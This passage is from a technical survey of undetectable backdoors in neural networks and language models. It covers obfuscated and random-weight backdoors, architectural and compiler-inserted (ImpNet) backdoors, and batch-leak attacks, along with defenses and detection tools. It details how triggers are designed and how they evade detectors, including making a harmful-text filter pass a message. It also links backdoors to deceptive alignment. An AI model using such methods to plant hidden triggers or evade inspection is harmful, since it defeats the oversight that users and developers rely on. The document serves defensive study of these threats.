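An attacker could also build a network that obeys any input containing a password. But an inspector who read the network would find the password and could then use the backdoor too. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with obfuscation, which rewrites a program to be very hard to understand without changing its behavior. The paper uses a particularly strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

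In this version of the game, an honest developer trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. The attacker also delivers an obfuscated network. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient inspector can distinguish the two networks, even with access to the architecture and all the weights. The attacker can get any answer they choose by slightly changing any input, and others cannot learn to do this from examples.

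Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Their version also requires steganography, a way of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, because words don't have last digits that an attacker can adjust unnoticed.

The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, since indistinguishability obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. The guarantee applies only where honest developers also obfuscate their networks. A buyer could avoid this backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

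### A weakness that honest networks share

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove statistical undetectability for networks with many layers. These networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer uses random weights from a bell curve to compress the input from n numbers to a smaller number, m. Training never changes these weights.
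- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, so two inputs that are far apart after the first layer remain fairly far apart in the output.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor is a secret list of n numbers, each either 1 or −1, which the first layer maps to nearly zero. Adding this list to an image, or a multiple of it for a larger change, alters every pixel but leaves the output nearly the same. The attacker could use two such quite different inputs to cause a false match in a security system, for example, but cannot use the backdoor to choose the network's output.

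To plant the backdoor, the attacker chooses the secret list first and then draws first-layer weights that nearly cancel it. Honestly drawn weights also nearly cancel many such lists. The attacker's procedure favors weights that nearly cancel an unusually large number of lists, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from one set of weights to another, so the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of networks. An honestly trained network has the same weakness, but its trainer doesn't know a list that exploits it, and finding one would require solving a lattice problem that is assumed to be hard. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't rely on that assumption.

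TV is at most about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the backdoor is harder to detect when the first layer compresses the input more. A simple test, adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights, comes close to this limit. The sum averages m × n for an honest network and about m less for a backdoored one.

For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If the first layer compresses the photograph to 256 numbers, this test is right about 50.6% of the time on a single network, which is barely better than guessing. An inspector who received about 13,000 such networks, either all clean or all backdoored, could combine the results and be right about 95% of the time.

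The researchers also tried the backdoor on small grayscale pictures of clothing, where the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. With so little compression, the same test would be right about 58% of the time. In another experiment, on a single layer with 100 inputs, the secret list brought the output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best lists that three search algorithms found. But the cancellation was so exact that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. The researchers think the backdoor may still be computationally undetectable in such cases.

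They also criticize the earlier cosine-based backdoor because someone without its secret can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than those the secret provides. An inspector can't detect that backdoor, but it gives its owner little advantage over other attackers.

| Construction | Models covered | Inspector it defeats | What the secret allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box | Changing the answer for any input |
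| Random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient, white-box | Flipping the answer for any input |
| Obfuscation | Any network that the developer obfuscates after training | Efficient, white-box | Choosing the answer for any input |
| Compressing first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Any, white-box | Finding a different input with nearly the same output |

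### How closely the models resemble those in use

The two constructions that tamper with random numbers need a first layer that never changes. Most networks in use also start with random weights, but training changes all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* leaves open whether an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in the starting weights that would survive ordinary training.

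In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) also note that the networks in the 2022 proof bear little resemblance to deployed ones. They therefore plant a backdoor in already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Their attack adds a faint pattern to the network's final layers and covers it with random noise. Finding the pattern is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a weak signal that affects only a few of many noisy measurements. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can detect the signal when it is weak enough.

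On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% for the three architectures, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across three datasets, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

The proof compares the backdoored classifier with the original plus similar noise, not with an honestly trained classifier. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noise doesn't change the original's answers, so a sound detector should accept the noisy version as clean. But a buyer may have other reasons to reject the noisy version. Anyone with a trusted copy of the original would see that the final layers had changed, and an honest supplier would have no obvious reason to add the noise. The loss of accuracy might also make a buyer suspicious.

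### Noticing the trigger when it arrives

The attacker eventually has to use the backdoor, and this gives the defender another chance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has a full description of the model and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They define a different game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
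2. One of those inputs becomes the trigger at random.
3. The attacker modifies the classifier so that it gives a different answer on the trigger. The modified version may disagree with the honest one on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal odds, either the honest classifier and an ordinary input or the modified classifier and the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look identical.

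A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way.

To win, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect classifier, trains new classifiers on separate samples of those inputs, and takes a vote of the new classifiers on the input in question. A backdoor that changes few answers seldom affects the samples, so the vote usually matches the honest classifier's answer. If the suspect classifier's answer differs from the vote, the input is probably a trigger. If the VC dimension d is 10, the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000, and each sample has about 20,000 inputs, the defender is right at least 99.8% of the time. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so for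 them the guarantee covers only backdoors that change a much smaller share of answers.

This defense can take impractically long, but it becomes efficient for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, it is even faster to check how many questions an input goes through. If the inputs are random strings of bits, each has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of following any particular path of 40 questions. Even in a tree with a million paths, an ordinary input will almost never take a path that long, so an input that does is probably a trigger.

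Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense exists for some classes of functions, including circuits of moderate size, again assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can recognize triggers in every possible network. A method might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

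### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The defender works out the answer for a given input from the model's responses to random inputs, instead of trusting the model's direct answer.

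Suppose the correct answer for an input x is 3x + 2, but an attacker has made the model answer 99 when x is 10. The defender tests two random inputs, 4 and 7, and gets 14 and 23. A straight line through these results gives 32 at x = 10, which is correct. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of the inputs without visibly lowering the model's accuracy, so the model will answer most random inputs correctly. The defender repeats the procedure with new random inputs and takes the median result, so that an occasional corrupted answer doesn't change the outcome.

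Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a version of this method works when the true answers lie close to a linear function or a polynomial and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region. The defender needs only black-box access to the model and does not need labeled examples. But the method magnifies the model's ordinary errors. In the basic version for linear functions, the errors grow in proportion to the number of input variables. For a different class of problems, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the researchers can produce an entire clean model.

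The guarantee requires no trust in the model, but the defender must know that the task has a suitable structure. The correct labels for photographs, for example, are unlikely to follow a simple formula. Goldwasser and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real systems.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proposes a defense that requires less structure. The defender makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. This can neutralize triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this weakness by testing inputs from the whole range.

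### What the weights conceal and the random draw reveals

In both constructions that tamper with random numbers, the attacker departs from honest training only when drawing the first layer's weights. The data, the training code and every later calculation can be exactly what the customer ordered. The first part of Clifford and colleagues' claim, that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where an attacker inserts them, has now been proved for these models. In the version with cosines, the proof depends on lattice problems being hard to solve.

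Publishing the random numbers after training doesn't help, because an attacker's numbers look like honestly drawn ones. The customer needs either evidence of how the trainer drew the numbers or control over the draw, for instance by supplying the numbers. An attacker who has to use someone else's random numbers cannot fit them to a secret.

Similarly, in Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender cannot recognize the trigger by examining the finished obfuscated circuit, but could do so easily with the key that the attacker used to build it. The researchers study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only when it appears to be in training. They suggest that access to the whole training process might let a developer detect what cannot be found by examining the finished system.

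*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a different case, in which attackers poison the training data and can influence training only through the labels of the examples. The model then has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training procedure and learn to recognize triggers about as well as the model does. Poisoning therefore can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

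Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem. An attacker who wants this kind of cryptographic protection therefore needs another method, such as using the random numbers or changing the weights directly. Poisoned models are still not easy to inspect, because a buyer rarely has examples of the trigger.

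These proofs do not establish the second part of Clifford and colleagues' claim, that such backdoors are very difficult to remove at any other stage. Goldwasser and colleagues' method removes backdoors that nobody can detect, as long as the task has the right structure.

Controlling the random numbers is also not enough if the customer relies on the supplier for expertise as well as computing power, because a supplier who chooses the architecture and training method has other places to put a backdoor.

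## Backdoors in the model's architecture

A customer who controls the data, the random numbers and the training may still copy the architecture from someone else's code. An attacker can build a backdoor into that code from operations that have no weights. Training adjusts only weights, so it cannot change the backdoor.

### A path without weights

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced this kind of backdoor in image classifiers. They added a connection that carries the original image past the trained layers to a point late in the network. There, a fixed calculation detects a small black-and-white checkerboard, roughly by multiplying the amount of white in each patch of the image by the amount of black. If both amounts range from 0 to 100, a white wall gets 100 × 0 = 0 and a checkerboard gets 50 × 50 = 2,500. The network adds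 the result to its ordinary signal. The result barely changes that signal for a clean image, but far outweighs it when the image contains the checkerboard.

The path starts at the original image because the attacker can't predict the weights that the customer's training will produce, and fixed arithmetic couldn't detect the checkerboard after several layers with unknown weights. The path also has to bypass the trained weights, since training might adjust them to cancel the signal. Even then, the rest of the network can learn to compensate if the detector often activates on clean training images.

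To test whether the backdoor survives retraining, the researchers first trained a backdoored network on CIFAR-10. Then, as a defender might, they replaced all its weights with random ones and trained it on clean photographs of 12 celebrities, repeating the training 50 times. The backdoor in the architecture survived, but a BadNets backdoor and one made by editing weights directly did not. The checkerboard cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level, no better than guessing, while accuracy on clean images was only modestly lower than without the backdoor.

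In one set of examples, the retrained network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. The attackers could disrupt the network's output but couldn't choose the wrong answer it gave, because their signal didn't target any particular class. The answer depended on the weights that training happened to produce.

### Choosing the trigger and the answer

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both restrictions. They built logic gates from ordinary operations without weights and combined them into detectors for any pattern they liked. Such a detector, d(x), outputs 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If f(x) is the original network's output, one design replaces it with

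f*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d(x))

On a clean input, d(x) is 0 and the output is unchanged. On an input with the trigger, the output is zero whatever the weights are, so training can't fix this even if the trigger appears in the training data.

Other designs let the attacker choose the network's answer. Suppose a network gives an image of a stop sign a score of 7 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". The attacker adds an operation that contributes 10 · d(x) to the "speed limit" score, where d(x) is 1 if image x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The scores stay the same on a clean image, but the trigger raises the "speed limit" score to 12, so the network answers "speed limit".

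Langford and colleagues tested 12 types of backdoor on CIFAR-10. All had a 100% attack success rate, and none reduced accuracy on benign inputs. Ten needed at most 22 extra lines of code, and 11 slowed the network by 8% or less.

When trained with the same random numbers, the backdoored and clean networks ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights. Weight analysis therefore can't detect the backdoor, and subtracting the weights of a trusted original gives zero everywhere. Data filters fail because the attacker never touches the data. Neural Cleanse runs the whole network, so it could in principle find the trigger, but it searches by following small improvements, and there are none if the backdoor's trigger detector outputs 0 until the entire pattern is right.

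### Whether reviewers notice

Anyone who reads the code can see the added operations, so Langford and colleagues asked 11 computer science students, five of them PhD candidates, to review model architectures. In the first part, the participants knew nothing about backdoors and chose between pairs of models. They picked the backdoored model in 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one. Their reasons had more to do with familiarity and coding style than with the backdoor, which they either didn't mention or dismissed.

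The researchers then explained what these backdoors do and gave participants two minutes to examine each architecture. Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews (37%), based on the figures for each architecture, although the printed total is 10. They were unsure about half of their correct identifications. They also suspected something harmless in 10 of 25 reviews of clean architectures, so a reviewer's suspicion was weak evidence of a backdoor. Across the whole study, participants were most suspicious of a standard routine for downloading trained weights.

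The researchers treat these results as anecdotal because the study was so small, and a security audit would take far longer than two minutes. But larger models may be harder to review. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that process both images and text. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, they argue that backdoors are even harder to detect in these models, which combine several modules. Software may already be better at spotting backdoors than a hurried person. In January 2024, Google's Bard identified about half of Langford and colleagues' six backdoored architectures, while GPT-3.5 found almost none, and language models have improved greatly since then.

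### Leaks between users

A server often processes several users' requests together, as a batch, to make better use of its hardware. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added operations that break this separation when the attacker's prompt contains a trigger. One version gives the attacker a copy of another user's answer, and another replaces that user's answer with one the attacker chose. Together, the two versions added 19 operations to a language model that already had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to its 5.7-gigabyte file.

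A third version steers the other user's answer in a chosen direction. For example, it can make the model repeat the user's question, which the attacker could then read. With the backdoor in the best place, this worked in 88% to 100% of tests on three models. But the attacker can't choose whose requests share a batch, so targeting a particular person would be difficult.

These backdoors would probably not survive retraining. Their trigger detector compares a number the trained model calculates with a stored value, and new weights would change that number. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation, and the vector has the intended effect only with the original weights. A backdoor in the architecture is likely to survive retraining only if neither its detector nor its effect depends on what the model has learned.

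Küchler and colleagues also developed a check that can prove a model doesn't leak in this way. It numbers the users in a batch and follows their data through the model's computation graph. For every value in the calculation, it records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it:

- A value that depends only on user 3 has the label (3, 3).
- Multiplying it by one of the model's weights leaves the label unchanged, because weights don't belong to any user.
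- Adding a value from user 5 changes the label to (3, 5), which reveals that the two users' data have mixed.

Later operations can't hide the mixing, because they can never raise the lowest number or lower the highest. If everything in user 3's output has the label (3, 3), no other user's data can have affected it. The check works without the trigger because it covers every route that data could take, including routes that normal inputs never use.

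The guarantee applies to one fixed set of input sizes, so a defender must repeat the check for each size in use. It also assumes that the server handles batches correctly and that the compiler adds nothing to the graph. It doesn't cover timing leaks or rule out other backdoors. For example, a classifier that labels a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign can pass, because each answer depends only on that user's own image.

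The researchers ran the check on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither result, presumably because they didn't process batches or because the tool couldn't handle their operations or input sizes. The check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models.

The 269 leaks seem to have been accidental. They came from a standard operation for dynamic quantization, which uses the smallest and largest values in the whole batch to decide how to round numbers. One user's extreme value can therefore make the rounding coarser for everyone else in the batch. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit.

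For this class of backdoor, the check is an exception to Clifford and colleagues' claim. It works on the exported graph, so it can find a leak that someone added earlier in the source code, even if the trigger is unknown. An alarm identifies a real path between users, which the developers should remove even though its presence doesn't prove sabotage.

### Reading the graph and comparing it with a published design

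No comparable proof exists for backdoors that change only the attacker's own result, so defenders have to look for suspicious structures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting every architecture with a direct connection from input to output. But Langford and colleagues built a trigger detector that reads only the network's output scores and needs no such connection. Harmless networks can also look suspicious. For example, part of the computational graph of YOLOv5, a popular network for finding objects in images, looks much like a backdoor.

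Banning particular operations is also impractical. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate from four common operations. A more promising approach is to inspect the few places where fixed operations can read the original input, the final output or the output of layers whose weights never change. A backdoor's trigger detector must get its information from one of these places if it has to work with any weights. The inspector also needs a suitable tool, because one common program for drawing graphs shows only the parts with weights, so it leaves out most of these backdoors.

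If the architecture has a published design, the defender can compare the model's graph with the published one and examine only the differences. The 19 operations that Küchler and colleagues added would be easy to spot if the same software had exported both graphs. But versions without a backdoor often differ too. The ResNet18 network in PyTorch's model library, for example, differs from both the original paper and a popular community version. Childress and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep an exact specification of the architecture to compare against. A defender who finds an added branch can delete it. If the branch's detector outputs exactly zero on clean inputs, deleting the branch won't change the model's normal behavior.

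### Reported cases

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that the company's scanner found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Childress and colleagues' survey gives the same numbers for structures resembling architectural backdoors, and suggests that such backdoors are already circulating. But Protect AI's total covers issues of every kind, so it doesn't show how many models might have a backdoor in the architecture.

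The survey also calls the company's findings the first confirmed examples of backdoors added during model export, but elsewhere acknowledges that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. PAIT-ONNX-200, the code it cites for one of these findings, is the name of a scanner rule. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* explains that the rule's category typically involves a parallel path from input to output, which harmless models can also have.

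In July 2026, the rule marked a model from the chipmaker Nvidia as "Suspicious", according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. It had earlier flagged two small game-playing agents the same way, as listed in Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*. Both games are standard exercises from the same software toolkit, as is SoccerTwos, the survey's example of a flagged model. The rule may be reacting to something the toolkit normally exports. Another security company, JFrog, describes a similar category in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*. These categories show that vendors take the threat seriously, but none of these pages documents a working backdoor that an attacker planted in a public model.

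### Rebuilding the model from trusted code

A defender can avoid much of this investigation by discarding the supplied architecture. They build the same design using code from a trusted source, then load only the numbers from the supplier's weight file. This leaves out any operations the supplier added. The supplied weights should work just as well in the trusted architecture, because Langford and colleagues' backdoors leave them identical to those of a clean model. If a backdoor stores extra data among the weights, such as Briglia and colleagues' vector, the file will contain an entry with no counterpart in the trusted architecture. The defender should investigate that entry rather than tell the software to ignore it.

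Loading the model's weights into trusted code removes the backdoor without anyone having to find it, and costs far less than retraining. The trusted code must implement exactly the same design, but many recent language models have unusual components and come with their own code, so the supplier may be the only source. A customer who receives only a compiled file may be unable to recover the weights in a usable form. The weight file must also be in a format that cannot run code when opened.

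If no trusted code exists, the defender can add a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer alters the input before it reaches the detector, so the attacker's pattern may no longer match. In Langford and colleagues' tests, the added layers disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. But the backdoor is still in the model, and a different input might activate it.

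Rebuilding the architecture does not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the defender loads those weights into the rebuilt model. The defender also has to compile the model with a trustworthy compiler, since a compromised one can add operations to a clean architecture.

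## ImpNet: a backdoor inserted by the compiler

A compiler can insert a backdoor while turning a trained model into machine code, even if the customer cleaned the data, drew the random numbers, wrote the architecture and trained the model. Clifford and colleagues built ImpNet to demonstrate this, posting the work in 2022 and publishing it in 2024. The compiler adds the backdoor after training, so the training data, the weights and the architecture's source code are all clean.

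### What the compiler adds

The malicious compiler makes a small change to the model's graph of operations. It adds a trigger detector, d(x), like those in Langford and colleagues' architectural backdoors, and a switch that chooses between the model's output, f(x), and the output the attacker wants, m. The compiled program computes

(1 − d(x)) · f(x) + d(x) · m

Suppose a filter for harmful text gives a threatening message a score of 0.97, and the attacker has set m to 0.02. Without the trigger, d(x) is 0, so the program computes 1 × 0.97 + 0 × 0.02 and the filter blocks the message. With the trigger, d(x) is 1, so it computes 0 × 0.97 + 1 × 0.02 and the message passes.

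A reviewer can find an architectural backdoor in the model's source code, but ImpNet's extra operations don't appear in any file the model's developers wrote.

Clifford and colleagues added ImpNet to TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, and found that it had a negligible effect on the compiled model's speed and memory use. The attacker doesn't know in advance which models people will compile, so the compiler has to recognize, for example, whether a model handles images or text and use a suitable trigger, as Ross Anderson explained in the comment that Schneier reproduced.

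The trigger is a pattern of repetition, defined by a list of ones and zeros. The same value must appear at every position marked 1 and at no position marked 0. The phrase "and it works and is versatile and", from Clifford and colleagues' poster, fits the list 1001001. Any other word could replace "and", and the phrase can appear anywhere in the text. In the main text demonstration, the trigger was the spacing of seven "and"s in a long sentence. The image trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel patch in which some color values differed from the patch's average by a single step, too small a difference for anyone to see.

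### Three routes to a victim

In the simplest scenario, the user downloads a model that someone else has compiled. This is common, since apps usually contain models that are at least partly compiled. The attacker could distribute a model with any other kind of backdoor just as easily, but ImpNet has no effect on clean inputs and is harder to find.

In another scenario, the user has a trustworthy model but uses an infected compiler, which may have come with the device or may run on a third party's servers. Clifford and colleagues think this attack would work on most users, because modern compilers are extremely complicated and proprietary ones are hard to audit.

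The remaining route is to contribute ImpNet to the compiler project itself, hidden in support for a new chip or in a new optimization pass (a step that makes compiled models faster). Whether this succeeds depends on how carefully the project's developers review contributions and whether they accept code in binary form. The threat is plausible, since in December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious dependency into test releases of PyTorch, which had over 15 million downloads a month.

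Clifford and colleagues inserted the backdoor at the graph level, but code for a new chip runs later, after the compiler has converted the graph to the operator representation. An attacker using that code would have to insert the backdoor there. The researchers tried this with a backdoor that relied on a difference in timing to overwrite the model's answer with the attacker's, which would be harder to spot by reading the code. TVM turned the parallel steps into sequential ones, so the backdoor didn't work.

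### A perfect score by construction

ImpNet's attack success rate was 100%, and it caused no decrease in benign accuracy. The paper's comparison table gives BadNets an average success rate of 92.7% and an average accuracy decrease of 2.4%. ImpNet's perfect results mostly confirm that the researchers wrote its detector correctly, because the detector is ordinary program logic, and when it outputs 0, the formula leaves the model's answer unchanged. A network trained on poisoned data, by contrast, has to learn its trigger from examples.

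Clifford and colleagues say that earlier backdoors did not perform this well, but the same table lists scores identical to ImpNet's for the backdoors from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which include the signature check. ImpNet's novelty is where the attacker inserts the backdoor.

### How many triggers would a defender have to try?

Clifford and colleagues call ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", partly because of the trigger's entropy. They define this as the number of yes-or-no guesses that a defender who knows the trigger's style would have to get right to find it. If the defender also knows that there are Q "and"s and that each gap between them can take K lengths, the paper gives the entropy as

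E = log₂(K^Q)

In the example, K is 9 and Q is 7, which gives 9⁷ (4,782,969) possible triggers, or about 22 bits of entropy. The formula overcounts because seven "and"s have only six gaps between them. The correct number is 9⁶ (531,441), or about 19 bits.

A defender could test every possible trigger by inserting each one into text that the model normally blocks and checking whether any version passes. If the model can classify 1,000 texts a second, testing 4.8 million triggers takes 80 minutes, and testing 531,441 takes about nine minutes.

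The search could be much shorter still, because the trigger works anywhere in the text. A 500-word text has room for about 80 gaps of average length, and every run of six consecutive gaps is a separate candidate, so about 7,000 carefully arranged texts could cover all 531,441 candidates.

Clifford and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for the trigger and found no match. Ordinary test data is therefore very unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident, but a defender looking for it can write test texts that would not appear in an encyclopedia. The attacker can respond with a longer trigger, since each extra "and" multiplies the number of possible triggers by nine. Using 14 "and"s would allow about 2.5 trillion triggers, though a natural sentence with that many correctly spaced "and"s takes effort to write. The attacker can also use invisible characters instead of a word, but software can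 easily flag those.

By contrast, no computer could find the image trigger by brute force. Each of the 100 pixels has three color values, and each value either matches the patch's base color or doesn't, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Testing many patterns in one image hardly helps, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains only about 46,000 overlapping patches of this size, which removes less than 16 of the 300 bits of entropy. The black-box claim is therefore sound for the image trigger, but for the text trigger it holds only against a defender who doesn't know the style, which is now public.

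### Existing defenses

Clifford and colleagues go through the known classes of defense and argue how each would perform against ImpNet, but they did not run the defenses.

| Defense | Where it acts | Effect on ImpNet |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or suppressing poisoned examples | Training data and training | None |
| Repairing the weights | Trained weights | None |
| Reconstructing the trigger, or diagnosing the model | Weights, architecture or black-box model | None |
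| Metamorphic testing | Compiler | None |
| Adding certified robustness with noise | Training data and inputs | Only the noise on inputs can help |
| Altering inputs before they reach the model | Inputs | Can disable the current triggers |
| Checking inputs for triggers | Inputs | Depends on the method |

Data filters and weight repair fail because ImpNet alters neither the training data nor the weights. Trigger reconstruction fails even on the compiled program, which does contain the backdoor. As with Langford and colleagues' backdoors, the backdoor's trigger detector reacts only to the complete pattern, so a gradual search such as Neural Cleanse gets no signal from partial matches.

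Metamorphic testing looks for compiler bugs by altering a model in a way that shouldn't affect its answers, such as adding a number at one step and subtracting it at the next. The tester compiles both versions and compares their answers. A compiler bug often affects only one version. ImpNet is in both, but the test inputs don't contain its trigger, so both versions give the right answers and the test doesn't detect it.

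STRIP checks an incoming image by blending it with several clean ones and comparing the model's answers. The answers vary for a clean image, but a robust trigger such as a bright sticker keeps producing the attacker's class. ImpNet's trigger depends on exact color values, which blending destroys, so the answers vary as they would for a clean image and STRIP does not flag the input.

The same fragility makes ImpNet vulnerable to defenses that alter the input. Compressing a photograph as a JPEG file or adding random noise can break the pattern before it reaches the detector. A text model's tokenizer, which splits text into words and word fragments, also alters the input, but this doesn't stop the attack because the attacker can predict the result and plan for it.

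Clifford and colleagues expect that an attacker could design sturdier triggers, for example by using an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the detector recognizes a slightly damaged pattern. Even if the image trigger repeated every bit three times, it would still have 100 bits of entropy, far too many to search. The defender could add stronger noise, but that also makes the model less accurate on clean images.

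Another possible defense inspects the outputs of the model's layers while the model runs, and might detect that they point to one answer while the program gives another. The researchers reply that the attacker could scramble the layers' outputs whenever the trigger appears, so that the input looks unlike any earlier one. A cautious operator might also find such an input suspicious.

### Running the model twice

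Clifford and colleagues also propose a defense. The user runs the model on the original input and again on a copy with a little random noise. If the two answers are completely different, the model probably has a backdoor. This is the reverse of STRIP, which tests for answers that stay the same when they should change.

The image trigger is very unlikely to survive the noise. Even if each of the 300 values had a 99% chance of surviving, the whole pattern would survive only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

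The check doubles either the time or the hardware needed for every answer. The user can't reduce this overhead by having the compiler combine the two runs into one program, because the compiler could then add ImpNet to the combined program and change both answers. Clifford and colleagues think the overhead may be acceptable where security matters most, but probably not on consumer smartphones.

The check has other limits. A trigger with an error-correcting code could survive in both copies, so the answers would agree. Clean images that the model finds hard to classify may change class when noise is added, and the paper gives no false-positive rate. It's also unclear what would count as a little noise in text. Swapping or deleting words can break the trigger's spacing, but deleting a "not" changes what the sentence means. The check works only when a trigger arrives, so it can stop an attack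 in progress but can't show that a model is free of backdoors before it is used.

The researchers also considered compiling each layer separately. The compiler would then never handle the model's input and output together, so it couldn't connect them directly. But it could make each layer copy the trigger onto an unimportant part of its output, carrying it through to the end. Using a different compiler for each layer would force an attacker to infect all of them to control the answer. But infecting only the first would still let the attacker ruin the model's results, and users would have to trust every additional compiler.

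### Reading the compiled file

The backdoor is present in the machine code, so an inspector can look for it there. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled BERT text model containing ImpNet using Ghidra, a free tool that converts machine code into code resembling the programming language C. The converted code for the whole model was tens of thousands of lines long. Its top-level structure was the same as without the backdoor, but one function of about 12,000 lines had grown by about 600 lines and called three additional functions, which tested for the trigger.

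The names of the added functions contained clues to what they did, such as "sliding window" and "equal". But harmless functions can have such names too, and an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove them. Ghidra had already failed to recover the names of 114 functions in the same file. Clifford and colleagues concluded that detection from the compiled model is "intractable in general, but possible with prior knowledge of the precise attack".

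This was a judgment from one model, with no measured detection rate. The trigger's entropy doesn't affect it, because someone who finds the detector can read the pattern from the machine code, build a triggered input and confirm the backdoor by running the model. An inspector could therefore rule out false alarms, which is rarely possible with backdoors in the weights. A more sophisticated attacker could prevent this with a signature check, which hides the working trigger even from someone who has found the code.

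### Decompilers for neural networks

A general-purpose tool like Ghidra recovers lines of code. A neural-network decompiler tries to recover the model itself: its operations, their connections and the weights. The first one to do this for fully optimized files appeared within days of the ImpNet preprint. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, described BTD, which works in three steps:

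1. A machine-learning model identifies the operation that each function in the file performs, such as a convolution.
2. BTD runs the program on any valid input and records which functions read the results of which others. This gives the graph.
3. It works out the size of each operation and extracts the weights by analyzing the arithmetic in the recorded run.

BTD recovered models from 65 files in 60 hours, and almost all of them behaved identically to the originals after recompilation.

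BTD's first step, identifying the operations, is less dependable than this suggests. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data. With the overlap removed, BTD correctly identified 55% to 80% of operations on average, depending on the compiler and version. The paper's own decompiler, also called NeuroDeX, has a language model read each function's code and choose the operation from a list. It identified 99.2% of operations in TVM files and 97.6% in files from another compiler, GLOW. In a speed test on four networks, identifying the operations and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes per file. After the researchers corrected the remaining errors, partly by hand, the recovered models gave the same answers as the originals. For models with quantized weights, the answers matched only 72% of the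 time.

This should help an inspector, because ImpNet's detector runs on every input, with or without the trigger, so its functions would show up in the recorded run. A complete graph would contain an odd branch from the input to the final output, and a customer with the original architecture could see that the branch wasn't part of it.

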